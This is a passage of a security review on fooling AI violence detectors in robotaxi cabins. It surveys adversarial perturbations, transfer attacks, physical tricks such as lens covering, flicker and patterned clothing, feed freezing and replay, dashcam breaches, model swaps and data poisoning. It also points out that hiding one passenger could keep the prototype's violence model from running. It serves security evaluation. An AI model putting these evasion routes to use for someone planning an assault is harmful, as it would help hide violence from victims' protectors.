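In the published peer reviews of Santos and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the dataset very small, with 12 violent scenarios and 8 harmless ones, and asked what justified confidence in the results. The team replied that 640 scenes was similar in size to other violence datasets. The reviewer answered that this did not guarantee confidence and asked the team to say so in the paper. The criticism is fair because the test set has only three pairs of actors and, if every pair recorded equally often, came from about 120 recordings. The six-point gap between X3D and I3D on clean video could easily reflect how those six people moved.

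The same reviewer asked for all the experimental settings, but the published paper gives settings for training and still omits those for the attacks. The other reviewer objected that the attacks were already well known and that the work added nothing new to research on them. This reviewer also had the team narrow the title, which had promised a general study of in-car detectors. Neither reviewer raised further objections in the third round. The team presents the application to cars as its main contribution and describes the research as early-stage.

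### The passenger with a jammer

The passenger in the team's scenario has a signal jammer but cannot compute this noise. The jammer's interference pushes the model in no particular direction, and in the linear example, undirected noise had about 1,550 times less effect than directed noise of the same size.

A jammer is also unlikely to add faint speckles to a digital picture, because interference with a wireless link tends to delay or destroy pieces of the video. A camera connected by cable has no wireless link to jam. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu and colleagues simulated the frozen, slowed and degraded footage caused by disrupting a Wi-Fi camera, and found that it could hide incidents and cause false alarms.

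Blacking out a frame, as in one of the Minho experiments, is therefore closer to jamming than adding computed noise is. It is still not a good match, because the team used the model to pick the most damaging frame, whereas a jammer would not choose which frames to destroy and would probably destroy many more.

### Attacks on surveillance detectors

Research on fixed surveillance cameras gives better evidence of how little change an attack needs. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) attacked seven published detectors of unusual events such as violence and accidents. These detectors must score every frame, but they learn from videos labelled only as "normal" or "abnormal" as a whole. The team wanted a baseline for its own defence, which trains a detector on attacked videos. None of the seven detectors had this protection.

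The attack is a version of PGD that changes the video at each step to lower the score of every abnormal frame and raise the score of every normal one. It ran for 1,000 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 0.5/255, or half of one brightness level.

The team measured the result by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector gets 100%, guessing gets 50%, and a detector that scores every normal frame above every abnormal one gets 0%. UCF-Crime contains surveillance footage of real crimes and accidents, and ShanghaiTech contains footage from a university campus.

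| Detector | UCF-Crime, clean | UCF-Crime, attacked | ShanghaiTech, clean | ShanghaiTech, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | 85.7% | 7.3% | 97.2% | 8.5% |
| TEVAD | 84.9% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 8.4% |
| MGFN | 84.3% | 11.8% | 93.9% | 7.1% |
| Base MIL | 80.7% | 4.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| UMIL | 86.8% | 4.7% | 96.8% | 2.8% |
| UR-DMU | 86.8% | 6.7% | 96.2% | 11.2% |
| VAD-CLIP | 88.0% | 8.2% | 97.5% | 3.6% |

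Results were similar on three further datasets, and no undefended detector scored above 12.1% under attack on any of the five datasets. The seven detectors differ in design, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one network.

Ordinary video files store brightness in whole steps, so the attack as tested, which changes brightness by half a step, would have to alter the values after the software had decoded the video. This limits the experiment more than it protects the detectors, because an attacker can make larger changes in whole steps. In a separate test on their own model, Nafez and colleagues allowed changes of two steps, and AUROC within the abnormal videos fell to between 0.0% and 0.6% on three datasets.

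That test also showed why attacking only the most suspicious moment isn't enough. Many of these detectors judge a whole video by its highest-scoring part. If the attacker tries to lower only that score, the gradient is zero for the rest of the video, which stays unchanged. Another violent moment with a score almost as high then sets the score for the whole video. Attacks of this kind left the model's AUROC at about 45% to 51%, while the attack on every frame brought it almost to zero.

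We cannot read the number of missed assaults directly from an AUROC near zero. The attack both raised the scores of normal frames and lowered those of abnormal ones, but a violent passenger only needs the abnormal scores to stay below the alert threshold, and AUROC does not measure whether they do. *Invisibility Cloak* (Karim and Yilmaz, 2025) concentrated on hiding incidents from the same kind of surveillance detector, and its attacks succeeded up to 99% of the time with full knowledge of the models.

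The detectors' scores on unaltered video also overstate how well they work. When Nafez and colleagues looked only at videos that contained something abnormal, the seven detectors scored between 60% and 69% on UCF-Crime before any attack. They could often tell an abnormal video from a normal one, but were not much better than guessing at picking out the abnormal moments within it. A detector in a vehicle has to pick out those moments, because most of a violent ride is peaceful.

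### Attacking without the model

An attacker without the operator's model can compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the operator's. In a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, Shumilin tried this on two networks that recognise violent photographs and are light enough to run on a phone or a camera. He trained both networks, Swiftformer-S and RepViT-M1.1, on the same collection of more than 10,000 images. Swiftformer-S recognised 98% of the violent ones and RepViT-M1.1 recognised 95%.

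He then attacked 100 violent images, changing each value by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 brightness steps out of 255. Every image was violent, so each successful attack is a missed detection. The transfer columns count only the altered images that had already fooled the network he made them for.

| Attack | Made for Swiftformer: success | Transfer to RepViT | Made for RepViT: success | Transfer to Swiftformer |
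|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87% | 29% | 100% | 89% |
| Auto-PGD | 100% | 78% | 100% | 36% |
| DeepFool | 90% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 4% | 100% | 2% |
| HopSkipJump | 34% | 32% | 77% | 5% |

Auto-PGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that will fool a given network. Their perturbations were the hardest to see but had almost no effect on the other network. Shumilin found that larger, more visible changes tended to transfer better. An attacker without access to the model may therefore have to choose between a perturbation that a reviewer could notice and one that probably won't work.

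The success of the attacks that did transfer was hard to predict. FGSM transferred much better from RepViT to Swiftformer than in the other direction, while Auto-PGD transferred better from Swiftformer to RepViT. Someone planning an assault would not know which of these cases applied to the operator's detector. The two networks had also learned from the same images, which may have made transfer easier than it would be against a detector trained on an operator's private footage.

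HopSkipJump is the only black-box attack in the table. It needs no substitute network because it repeatedly sends slightly altered images to the target network and uses only the answers. Against Swiftformer, it took an average of about 330 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for FGSM, and worked on only 34% of images. A robotaxi passenger cannot use it because the detector's answers never reach the cabin.

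The thesis covers only 100 images, all of them stills. Shumilin also points out that he did not round the altered images to whole brightness steps, which could change the success rates.

### Transfer between video models

Transfer is harder with video. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) compared six action-recognition networks and found that they relied on different temporal patterns. A perturbation computed on one network may therefore disturb a moment that another hardly uses. The paper proposes shifting the clip backwards and forwards in time, computing a gradient for each shifted copy and combining the gradients, so that the perturbation depends less on the exact moments that matter to the substitute network. This improved transfer considerably. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023)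 also describes the transfer of earlier video attacks as limited.

When an attack computed for one network also works on another, random changes to the video might achieve much of the same success. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) tests an attack that makes the video flicker by shifting the colour of each frame as a whole. With shifts of up to 5%, a flicker computed for the network MC3 changed its answer on 41.3% of clips. A flicker computed for a different network, R(2+1)D, did so on 18.4%, barely more than the 17.4% for the strongest kind of random flicker. Against a third network, R3D, the flicker computed for R(2+1)D changed the answer on 27.6% of clips, compared with 15.8% for random flicker and 34.3% for a flicker computed for R3D itself. With shifts of up to 20%, the transferred flicker fooled R3D on 74.6% of clips.

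Random flicker is far more effective here than random noise was in the linear example. A flicker is set by only three numbers per frame, one for each colour, so a random choice is much more likely to point roughly the right way. The networks in this study recognised general actions, not violence.

Attackers may do better if the operator built its detector on a public model. Developers often take a large video network that someone else has trained and published, called a backbone, and adapt it to their own task. The method in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) uses only the open-source backbone to compute perturbations that fool models built on it. The attacker doesn't need the finished model's parameters or training data, and doesn't have to train a substitute model. Keeping the finished model secret therefore gives an operator less protection, although the attacker still has to guess the right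 backbone and get the altered video into the system.

Rahman, Mustafa and Hossain (2023), in *Towards evaluating robustness of violence detection in videos using cross-domain transferability*, used attacks that transfer from one domain to another to test how robust violence detectors are. They studied violence in video generally, and no comparable study seems to exist for vehicle cabins, where an operator's private footage and unusual camera angle could make a public substitute less useful to an attacker.

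### From stored clips to a live ride

FGSM and PGD are hard to use on live video because the gradient for each frame depends on the whole clip. The attacker has to hold back the first frame until the last one has arrived. The delay is about half a second for 16 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second, but it would be about 7 seconds for a model like that of Zeidan and colleagues, which spreads its 16 frames over a clip of that length. Computing the perturbation takes more time, and 1,000 steps of PGD would add considerably to the delay. If the detector's clips overlap, each altered frame also has to work in every clip that contains it.

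A universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance to work on many different clips, avoids the delay. The flicker attack is universal, so it is a more realistic model of a live attack than the noise in the Minho experiment, even though it succeeded on fewer clips when the perturbation was small. The attacker would still need access to the video feed or a way to produce the same effect in front of the camera.

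Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these attacks on a violence detector used commercially in vehicles. The Minho team installed its models in a car but ran the attacks on recorded clips. The nearest precedent that Shumilin cites is a black-box study of cloud-based image detectors, including detectors of violent images. Such services return an answer for every picture, so researchers can test them without the company's help. To test a robotaxi's detector the same way, researchers would need the operator to confirm that it has one and to let them see the alerts.

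## Can someone inside the car deceive the camera?

A passenger can hide an assault from a cabin camera without any technical skill by covering the lens with a coat. This is the simplest kind of physical attack, which changes the scene or the light reaching the camera rather than the video data. Researchers have also used the gradient methods behind digital perturbations to compute printed patterns and flickering lights that mislead the software, though a person watching the video can still see what is happening. Almost all the evidence for these computed physical attacks comes from tests on models that detect people or recognise everyday actions, and there seems to be no published test of one on a violence detector in a vehicle.

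### Covering or dazzling the camera

A violence model scores whatever video it receives. When a coat covers the lens, the frames are nearly black and look nothing like the violent clips in the model's training data, so the model will probably give them a low score and raise no alert. A bright light can exceed the maximum brightness the camera sensor can record, which turns the area around the light plain white. Many cameras then darken the whole picture to compensate, which can reduce the passengers to silhouettes.

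Researchers do not seem to have tested covering the lens or shining a light into it on an in-vehicle detector, but both almost certainly work, since no software can find a fight in a picture that does not show it. Both are also easy to detect, because simple software can recognise a black or white picture and an attacker with a light has to keep it on the lens during the assault. Deliberate glare is harder to identify than a covered lens, because low sun or the exit from a tunnel can also wash out the picture. A check that reacted every time this happened would keep interrupting ordinary rides.

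A partly blocked view is harder still to tell apart from normal travel. Blocked views were a problem for the University of Minho team when it recorded MoLa InCar, as *AI based monitoring violent action detection data for in-vehicle scenarios* explains. The team wanted the position of each actor's joints, but too much of the body was out of sight inside the car, so it recorded the joints in a second set of performances outside the vehicle. It also kept every scene to two people because a third would have hidden more. These actors weren't trying to hide anything, but on a real ride a passenger who leans across another can cover the victim's face and hands while the picture stays bright and sharp. The testbed's sensors were at the rear-view mirror, and from there the front seats can hide an assault low in the back.

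### Violence with little movement

Some assaults show a detector few signs of violence, even when the camera has a clear view. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* describes the task as recognising acts such as physical conflict, striking and chasing. Mittal, Basak and Gautam (2024), in *DIFEM*, go further and treat rapid movement of certain joints, and how close one person's joints are to another's, as inherent properties of violence. Their method measures both from the outlines of people's skeletons and performs well on three standard datasets.

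That approach is poorly suited to the back seat of a car. Passengers there are always close together, so closeness is weak evidence of violence and the detector has to rely on movement. A whispered threat involves almost no movement, and a victim pinned against a door may move less than a passenger gesturing during a conversation.

A test on a bus gives some idea of how much these models rely on movement. For *Bus Violence*, Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues (2022) filmed ten actors on a moving bus and cut the footage into 1,400 clips, half of them violent. The violent clips showed fights, robberies and people kicking or tearing at the bus's equipment, while the others showed passengers sitting, standing or walking. The team trained six models on violence footage from fixed cameras and tested them on the bus clips. They gave one version of each model the colour video and another only the differences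 between consecutive frames, which preserve little except movement. The most accurate model, SlowFast, scored 76.0% with either input.

SlowFast still missed 42% of the violent clips in colour, although nobody was trying to deceive it. Across all models and training sets, average miss rates ranged from 38% to 99%, and the version that missed the fewest violent clips also flagged 32% of the harmless ones. The clips lasted two seconds at most, so a detector would have several chances to catch a longer fight. But the violent clips mostly showed the vigorous kinds of violence that such models learn from, and quieter kinds are likely to be harder to detect.

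The twelve violent scenarios in MoLa InCar include some quieter violence, such as strangling, sexual harassment and threats with a gun, knife or scissors, but ten of them also contain a blow, a stabbing or a shove. The harassment scene ends with the victim beating the harasser with a bag, so a model could label part of it correctly by recognising the victim's self-defence. The two scenarios without such an act are a robbery with scissors and a knife threat followed by unwanted touching. The accuracy figures for the Minho models combine all the scenarios, so they do not show how well the models did on these two. The dataset also has no sound, so a spoken threat appears only as posture and expression.

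Researchers often treat harassment as a separate problem with its own training data. *Video-Based Sexual Harassment Detection Using Fine-Tuned Video Transformers* (2026) compares three video models on 600 clips, twice as many as in an earlier version of the dataset. The paper describes its dataset as small and biased towards YouTube footage, and leaves sound, body pose and finer categories of harassment to future work. An operator therefore could not assume that such a model would work in a vehicle cabin.

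Detectors can miss quiet violence because of a gap in what they learn, and an offender can benefit from that gap without knowing it exists. Someone who plans an assault cannot rely on it, however, because a victim who struggles makes the kind of movement that the model is trained to detect. Quiet violence also leaves clear footage, so if the operator stores video, as Waymo does, the police can watch the assault afterwards even if no alert came in time to stop it.

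### Printed and worn patterns

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed images they had altered to fool a classifier and photographed the prints with a phone. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the classifier still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs. Researchers have since built on this experiment by computing patterns for posters, T-shirts, hats and glasses.

To make a printed pattern that misleads the model, an attacker places a trial version in many pictures and randomly varies the brightness, blur, size and angle. The attacker then adjusts the pattern to work across as many of these variations as possible while remaining printable. A faint pattern would fail under these variations, so the result is usually bold enough for anyone to see. Some patterns are made to look like ordinary decoration.

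Most of this work concerns single images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 attacks on tasks from reading traffic signs to recognising faces, but its list of tasks does not include recognising actions. Attacks on surveillance usually target a person detector, which draws a box around each person it finds. Dela Cruz and colleagues trace these attacks from a large printed patch in 2019 to clothing in 2026 that the wearer can activate with heat and that works against both ordinary and thermal cameras.

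A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector will not necessarily hide a punch from a violence model. The shirt's pattern is designed to stop a different network from detecting people, and a violence model that analyses the whole picture does not need to detect each passenger separately. To defeat the violence model directly, an attacker would have to compute a pattern that kept working as the wearer moved during a fight. Nguyen and colleagues say that action recognition is also hard to fool with disguises that people design by hand, such as masks and glasses with built-in lights. Most of those disguises hide the face, which makes little difference to a violence detector that does not need to identify people.

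### Flickering light

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, by Pony, Naeh and Mannor, provides the best evidence for a physical attack on action recognition. The attack makes the video flicker by changing only the overall colour of each frame, so an ordinary coloured lamp can imitate it. The team mainly attacked a version of I3D that recognised 400 everyday actions, and they had full knowledge of the network. Santos and colleagues later attacked I3D, among other networks, with digital noise.

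The table gives the results when the team added the flicker to stored video. The colour shift is the average change to a frame, as a share of the full brightness range.

| What the flicker had to work on | Average colour shift | Clips with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| One known clip | 1.0% | 100% |
| Any clip of one known action | 13.0% | 90.2% |
| Any clip | 15.5% | 93.0% |
| Any clip, starting at any moment | 18.0% | 83.1% |

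Only the last row resembles an attack on a live camera, because a passenger cannot know which frame the model will treat as the first in a clip. An attack that works on unknown clips needs a much larger colour shift than one that fools the model on a single known clip, and people can see the resulting flicker.

Random flicker also changed I3D's answer on up to 48% of clips at the strongest setting, about half the success rate of the computed flicker. A detector could therefore make mistakes under changing light with no attacker present, although passing street lamps would rarely alter every frame as sharply as the random flicker did.

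The success rates also overstate the danger to a violence detector. Any wrong answer out of 400 counts as a success, so a flicker that changed "slapping" to "punching" would count. A violence detector usually has only two answers, violent or not, and an attacker has to switch it from one to the other.

The team then tried the attack in a room where a person performed actions in front of a camera and a computer controlled the lamp. In one example, the model labelled ironing as drawing for as long as the attack was in full effect. The team had computed the lamp's flicker for this example from an earlier recording of a similar scene, and it worked even though the person's position and clothes had changed. A general flicker, computed without knowledge of the scene, also worked in the examples the team published. The paper shows that the attack can work through a real camera, but it gives no success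 rate for either version in the room.

The attack also took time to work, because I3D analysed 90 frames at a time, or 3.6 seconds of video from that camera, and its output changed only after enough frames had flickered. A passenger who started the light and the assault together might trigger an alert before the flicker took effect. Pony and colleagues suggest that a visible flicker could still succeed where no human watches the video, or where a viewer notices it but does not suspect an attack. At night, for example, a reviewer might think the flicker came from a phone screen.

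### Why these attacks lose force outside the laboratory

A digital perturbation reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it, but a physical pattern must still work after being altered by the printer, the light in the scene, the lens and the camera's processing. Printing loses fine detail, and different cameras record the same colours differently. Fabric bends with the body, and parts of the pattern go out of view as the wearer turns. A shirt that covers hundreds of pixels close to the camera may cover only a few dozen from across a street, too few to reproduce the pattern.

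One experiment suggests that an attack can still work when the distance to the camera changes. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, computed a single faint overlay to hide military and civilian vehicles from a detector. They used pictures of vehicles 1,500 metres away and tested the overlay at other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres, where it cut the detector's median score by more than 95%.

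A shirt's pattern becomes less effective with distance mainly because it appears smaller to the camera. The team instead added its overlay to the digital image after the camera had captured it, so the overlay always kept its full detail. A passenger cannot copy this method because it requires access to the detector's internals and the video feed.

Dela Cruz and colleagues propose five stages for testing physical attacks on surveillance: digital tests, laboratory trials with a real object, changes of distance and camera, persistence over time, and effectiveness against several kinds of sensor. Most papers cover only the early stages. The flickering-light study reached the laboratory stage, with a handful of examples and one type of camera. It also dealt with part of the timing problem by making the flicker work from any starting moment.

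### From street cameras to a cabin

Dela Cruz and colleagues judge a physical attack on a surveillance system by asking what persists over time, which sensors are involved, what object carries the attack and what fails in the system as a whole. These questions also help show how far results from streets and laboratories apply to a car.

A longer fight is harder to hide. Suppose that a fight fills ten clips and that a flicker has an 83% chance of hiding each one, the success rate in the last row of the table. If the outcomes were independent, the flicker would hide all ten clips only about 16% of the time (0.83^10 ≈ 0.16). But the clips show the same people in the same light, so the flicker might hide nearly all of them or hardly any. If the operator waits for several high scores in a row before raising an alert, the attacker could also fail to hide some clips without triggering one.

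Most published attacks target ordinary colour cameras. A flicker of visible light would have little effect on a thermal camera, which records heat, so results from colour video may not apply to a vehicle with other sensors. The heat-activated clothing shows that attackers can design one attack for two kinds of camera, but it targets systems that detect people, not violence.

The choice of carrier is less clear-cut. Changing distances, several viewpoints and unknown cameras make street attacks difficult, but a car removes much of that difficulty. A passenger sits at a short, almost fixed distance from what may be the only camera, and other cars in the fleet probably have the same model. A pattern would also fill far more of the picture than it does on a street. However, a seat belt and the passenger's own arms cover part of a shirt, and a struggle creases the rest. Daylight weakens a lamp's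 effect, and the victim can see the lamp and may knock it away.

The last question, about what fails in the system, rules out some attacks. Many street systems track people from frame to frame, and some attacks make them confuse one person with another. Mixing up the passengers has little effect on a detector that only has to tell whether violence is taking place. Hiding a person completely can have a larger effect, because in some designs the violence model runs only after another model has found the passengers.

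### When the violence model waits for a head count

The Minho prototype in *Fusion Object Detection and Action Recognition to Predict Violent Action* runs its violence model only after counting more than one person. An attacker alone with a victim would need to hide only one of them to keep the model from running. With three passengers, hiding one would leave a count of two, and the model would still run.

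This is an inference from the published design. The team did not test such an attack, and no one appears to have demonstrated it on the prototype. If the inference is right, it makes the research on patterned clothing much more relevant to vehicles. A shirt that could not disguise a punch might still hide the person throwing it, and so keep the violence model from flagging the punch. The code and training pictures for the prototype's person detector are public, so an attacker could build a similar model to practise on far more easily than they could copy a violence model trained on private footage.

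Even without a pattern, a passenger who lies across the seat or sits behind someone else can be left out of the count by accident. The detector's recall on public photographs is 0.707, so if it found each of two passengers independently, it would find both in about half of the pictures (0.707 × 0.707 ≈ 0.50). It could do much better in a car, where video gives it many chances to count them.

The seriousness of this weakness depends on how often the system counts people, which the paper does not explain. The lost-property model stops once it has found someone, so it is unclear how the system would notice a second passenger who gets in later. An attacker needs to hide only briefly if the system counts just at the start of a ride. Continuous counting would require the attacker to stay hidden throughout the assault, which is much harder in a struggle.

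The failure would also be hard to notice, because a count of one looks like an ordinary taxi ride with a single passenger, whereas a covered lens produces a black picture. The weapon detector would not provide an independent check against a blocked or dazzled camera, because all three models use the same colour video. The team found that the violence model worked about as well with a motion-sensitive camera, but used only colour video because a second stream could have slowed the system down.

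A designer could avoid relying on an exact count by starting the violence model whenever anyone is on board. That would use more computing power, particularly on rides with one passenger, and the system would still have to detect the first person.

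## Can the video, the model or the alert be tampered with?

A passenger can use a coat or a lamp to change what the camera sees, but an attacker with access to the equipment or the network behind it can change the video, the model or the alert. Researchers and criminals have broken into bus cameras and dashcams, but in the documented cases they mostly watched, copied or deleted footage. There seems to be no public case of anyone altering live cabin video to deceive a violence detector.

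The table follows the path from the camera to the reviewer.

| Point on the path | Tampering | What it would achieve | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera circuits | Electromagnetic interference | Coloured strips across the picture | Physical tests on 100 photographs; simulation on road scenes |
| Feed from camera to model | Freezing, delaying or replaying video | A miss or a false alarm | One Wi-Fi camera, then simulation |
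| Model and settings | A false update or a raised alert threshold | Misses in one vehicle or a whole fleet | Theft of models from a roadside camera |
| Training data | Clips that contain a hidden trigger | Misses whenever the trigger is in view | Attacks on other video models |
| Link to the operator | Blocking or slowing the connection | An alert that arrives late or never | Inference from how fleets connect their vehicles |
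| Alert and stored video | A false location, deleted footage | Help at the wrong address, lost evidence | Research on buses; dashcam breaches |

### Interference with the camera's signal

A camera's image sensor sends each picture to the processor row by row. A radio signal aimed at the circuits from close by can corrupt some rows so that they go missing. Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, and the software works out the other two from neighbouring points, using the order of the rows. A missing row shifts that order, so the software treats red and blue values as green, and green values as red or blue, which leaves a coloured strip across the picture.

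In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied how such strips affect the cameras that driverless cars use to watch the road. Most of their evidence comes from simulation. The physical evidence is 300 attacked pictures from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who rephotographed 100 images while injecting signals at each of three power levels. Each picture has up to 20 strips.

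To compare drawn strips with those from real attacks, Liao and colleagues used software to draw the same number of strips in the same places on the same 100 images. They ran twelve object-detection models on both sets and found no significant difference in how far accuracy fell, with p-values between 0.37 and 0.95. This supports using drawn strips, although a comparison of only twelve models could miss a modest difference. The comparison does not test whether an attacker could produce the strips in a moving car, because the team copied their positions from the real attacks.

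The main experiment added simulated strips to 10,000 road photographs. In clear weather, the vehicle-detection score of one model, HybridNets, fell from 0.755 to 0.647 with 1 to 6 strips, to 0.439 with 7 to 12, and to 0.250 with 13 to 20. Even the most severe attack reduced the models' scores by no more than about 14% on a second task, marking the area where the car could drive.

Neither task much resembles detecting violence, which depends on movement across many frames. Strips that moved between frames might hide a blow or look like movement themselves. The team tested no cabin camera. Liao and colleagues cite a demonstration that a device the size of a credit card can attack a car's camera at close range, but they say they chose simulation partly because professional-grade equipment is complex and expensive. A passenger close enough to use such a device could cover the lens for free. The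 main advantage of interference is that a striped picture looks like a fault, so the operator might send a technician instead of checking on the passengers.

### Frozen, delayed and replayed video

Mumcu and colleagues interfered with the Wi-Fi connection between a home security camera and a phone app. Restricting the camera's bandwidth slowed the video and lowered its resolution. When they forced the camera off the network, the video froze, then played at high speed to catch up once the connection returned.

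The team imitated the effects on recordings from two public datasets, CUHK Avenue and ShanghaiTech, rather than feeding this camera's video to a detector. They then scored three published anomaly detectors, which flag unusual events in general. Each disturbance started at a random moment and lasted 500 frames, or about 17 seconds. The video was slow for the first third, frozen for the next sixth and fast for the remaining half. The scores below are AUROC values, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

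| Detector | Dataset | Original video | Disturbed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFPN | Avenue | 0.85 | 0.684 |
| FFPN | ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| MNAD | Avenue | 0.885 | 0.74 |
| MOVAD | Avenue | 0.887 | 0.77 |

The table has only one result for ShanghaiTech because the developers of the other two detectors had not published versions trained on it. Since the disturbances started at random, much of the damage probably came from false alarms during normal footage rather than hidden events.

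The reason lies in how FFPN and MNAD work. They predict each frame from earlier ones and compare the prediction with the frame that arrives. They measure the match by the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the typical error (the root mean square) on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. An error of 5 steps gives a PSNR of about 34 decibels, and an error of 20 steps gives about 22. The detectors treat a drop in PSNR as a sign of something unusual.

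Freezing the video hides events. Every frame repeats the last one and is very easy to predict, so PSNR stays steady whatever happens in front of the camera. Slowing down or speeding up the video causes false alarms. When it slows down, the frames no longer follow one another at the usual pace, and PSNR repeatedly drops and recovers. When it speeds up, people move further between frames than the model predicts, and PSNR stays low until the video has caught up.

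To show that a freeze could hide an event, the team placed a longer one over the unusual event in one Avenue video. The drop in PSNR that had originally revealed the event disappeared. The team showed only one example, so the success rate is unknown, and an attacker would have to time the freeze to match the assault. These detectors also flag the fast stretch after a freeze, so a hidden assault might still trigger a late alarm.

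The team also tested an attack in which someone with inside access to the system repeats occasional frames too briefly for a person to notice. In the stronger version, FFPN's score on Avenue fell to 0.795 and MNAD's to 0.819. Frequent drops in PSNR suggested that the detectors would constantly raise false alarms.

A violence classifier would probably respond to changes of speed differently from a detector that predicts the next frame, because the optical-flow result from Minho suggests that the classifier relies mostly on movement. Slowing a punch might make it look gentle, and speeding up a hug might make it look like a struggle. Freezing the video should hide violence from both kinds of detector.

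Cameras built into a vehicle usually send their video to the onboard computer by cable, so this attack may not work on the feed that the model analyses. An attacker with access to the cable or the computer could still freeze the feed or replace it with a recording of an earlier, peaceful ride. Unlike a frozen image, a recording shows natural movement, and almost any peaceful ride should keep the violence score low. A reviewer who checked the feed would be harder to fool, because the recording would have to show the right passengers in the right clothes, with matching daylight and a matching view through the windows.

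### What intruders have done to vehicle cameras

The demonstration closest to an attack on a cabin detector took place on buses in Taiwan. Chiao-Lin Yu of the security company Trend Micro and Kai-Ching Wang of CHT Security presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Free Wi-Fi Leaves Buses Vulnerable to Remote Hacking* reports that the router for passengers' free Wi-Fi also served the bus's own systems, with no separation between the two, and that the onboard camera had easily guessed passwords. ThaiCERT's *Smart Bus Vulnerabilities Expose Risk of Remote Tracking, Control, and Surveillance* (2025) warns that attackers could watch the inside of the bus.

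Yuan and Yu write in *Securing Smart Transit* that an attacker in the demonstration could watch live camera feeds within a single bus ride. Their article appears on the website of VicOne, which sells vehicle security products, but Yu is one of the two researchers. These accounts describe access to the cameras, not changes to the picture. Yu told SecurityWeek that the protocols used on Taiwan's buses had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker who intercepted a connection could alter or forge its content. The examples he and Wang gave were of vehicle data, such as location and engine speed.

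Some dashcams face inwards, and ride-hailing drivers buy them partly as protection against violent passengers. A hacker broke into the systems of the dashcam company Nexar in 2025, as 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In* revealed. Every Nexar camera contained a digital key for uploading its footage, and that key also gave access to all other customers' footage. The hacker found more than 130 terabytes of data, according to Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025), and one clip appeared to show a driver picking up passengers. The key could also be used to delete other people's footage, the journalist Joseph Cox said in KJZZ's *A hacker accessed Nexar dash camera videos* (2025). Nexar fixed the flaw after Cox contacted the company.

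An attacker near the car may be able to stop a dashcam from recording. Chua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveThru Hacking*, analysed 24 models from 15 brands and found that 14 of the brands used the same default password on every unit. They then tried an automated attack on the dashcams of 40 volunteers in Singapore during a simulated six-minute visit to a drive-through restaurant, and it succeeded on 11. On some models, an attacker could switch off recording or delete footage. Fourteen of the 29 failures happened because the dashcam's model or settings differed from those the team had prepared for, so a better-prepared attacker might succeed more often.

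Tests by the British consumer organisation Which? provide the closest evidence that video could be altered. In *79% of smart dash cams we tested had security issues*, Pears describes weaknesses that let an attacker open and potentially modify stored video files. Such an attack would be difficult and would usually require the attacker to be very close to the camera.

Deleting or editing a stored file can destroy evidence, but it cannot stop an alert that the detector has already raised. Switching off the recording might not affect a detector that receives its video directly from the camera. More seriously, Chua and colleagues gained full control of a dashcam by combining some of its flaws. If a detector ran on such a device, an intruder could presumably change its video or switch the detector off.

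Robotaxi cameras may be much better protected than consumer dashcams, but there is little public evidence either way. Chua and colleagues point out that factory-fitted dashcams in some luxury cars often come from the same manufacturers as consumer models. Dashcams from different brands also often share hardware and software, so one flaw can affect several brands.

Attacks on cameras can spread far beyond a single vehicle. Hackers compromised more than 14,500 internet-connected Dahua cameras in 35 days, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026), and the recovered files included captured images. The notice does not describe the devices as vehicle cameras, but a fleet of identical cabin cameras with a shared password would be an easier target for such a campaign than thousands of separately owned devices.

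### A replaced model

An intruder who can install software on a vehicle could suppress alerts without altering the video. They could replace the model with one that gives every clip a low score, or keep the real model and raise the alert threshold. An attack through the operator's update system would do the most damage, because one false update could reach every vehicle in the fleet.

Hackers have copied the detection models from a surveillance camera, though no one appears to have done this to a violence detector. According to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*, they took down a roadside camera made by Flock Safety and copied its storage. They found an encryption key in an unencrypted section and used it to unlock videos and images. WIRED later ran the recovered detection models on test footage. The case shows that stealing a model from a single unit is a practical risk.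 A copied model gives an attacker the knowledge needed to compute perturbations, although copying it does not change how other cameras work.

A disabled detector could go unnoticed because real assaults are rare, but the absence of its usual false alarms would help to expose it. Suppose the detector in one vehicle normally averages three false alarms a day, independently of one another. The chance of a day without any is e⁻³, or about 5%, and the chance of three such days in a row is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. An operator that counted alerts for each vehicle would notice the drop within days, though perhaps not before an assault the attacker had planned for the first evening.

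### Poisoned training data

A backdoor avoids this problem because the detector works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, comes into view. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means adding or altering examples so that the model learns to link the trigger with the wrong answer. For a violence detector, the attacker would want the model to classify clips containing the trigger as harmless.

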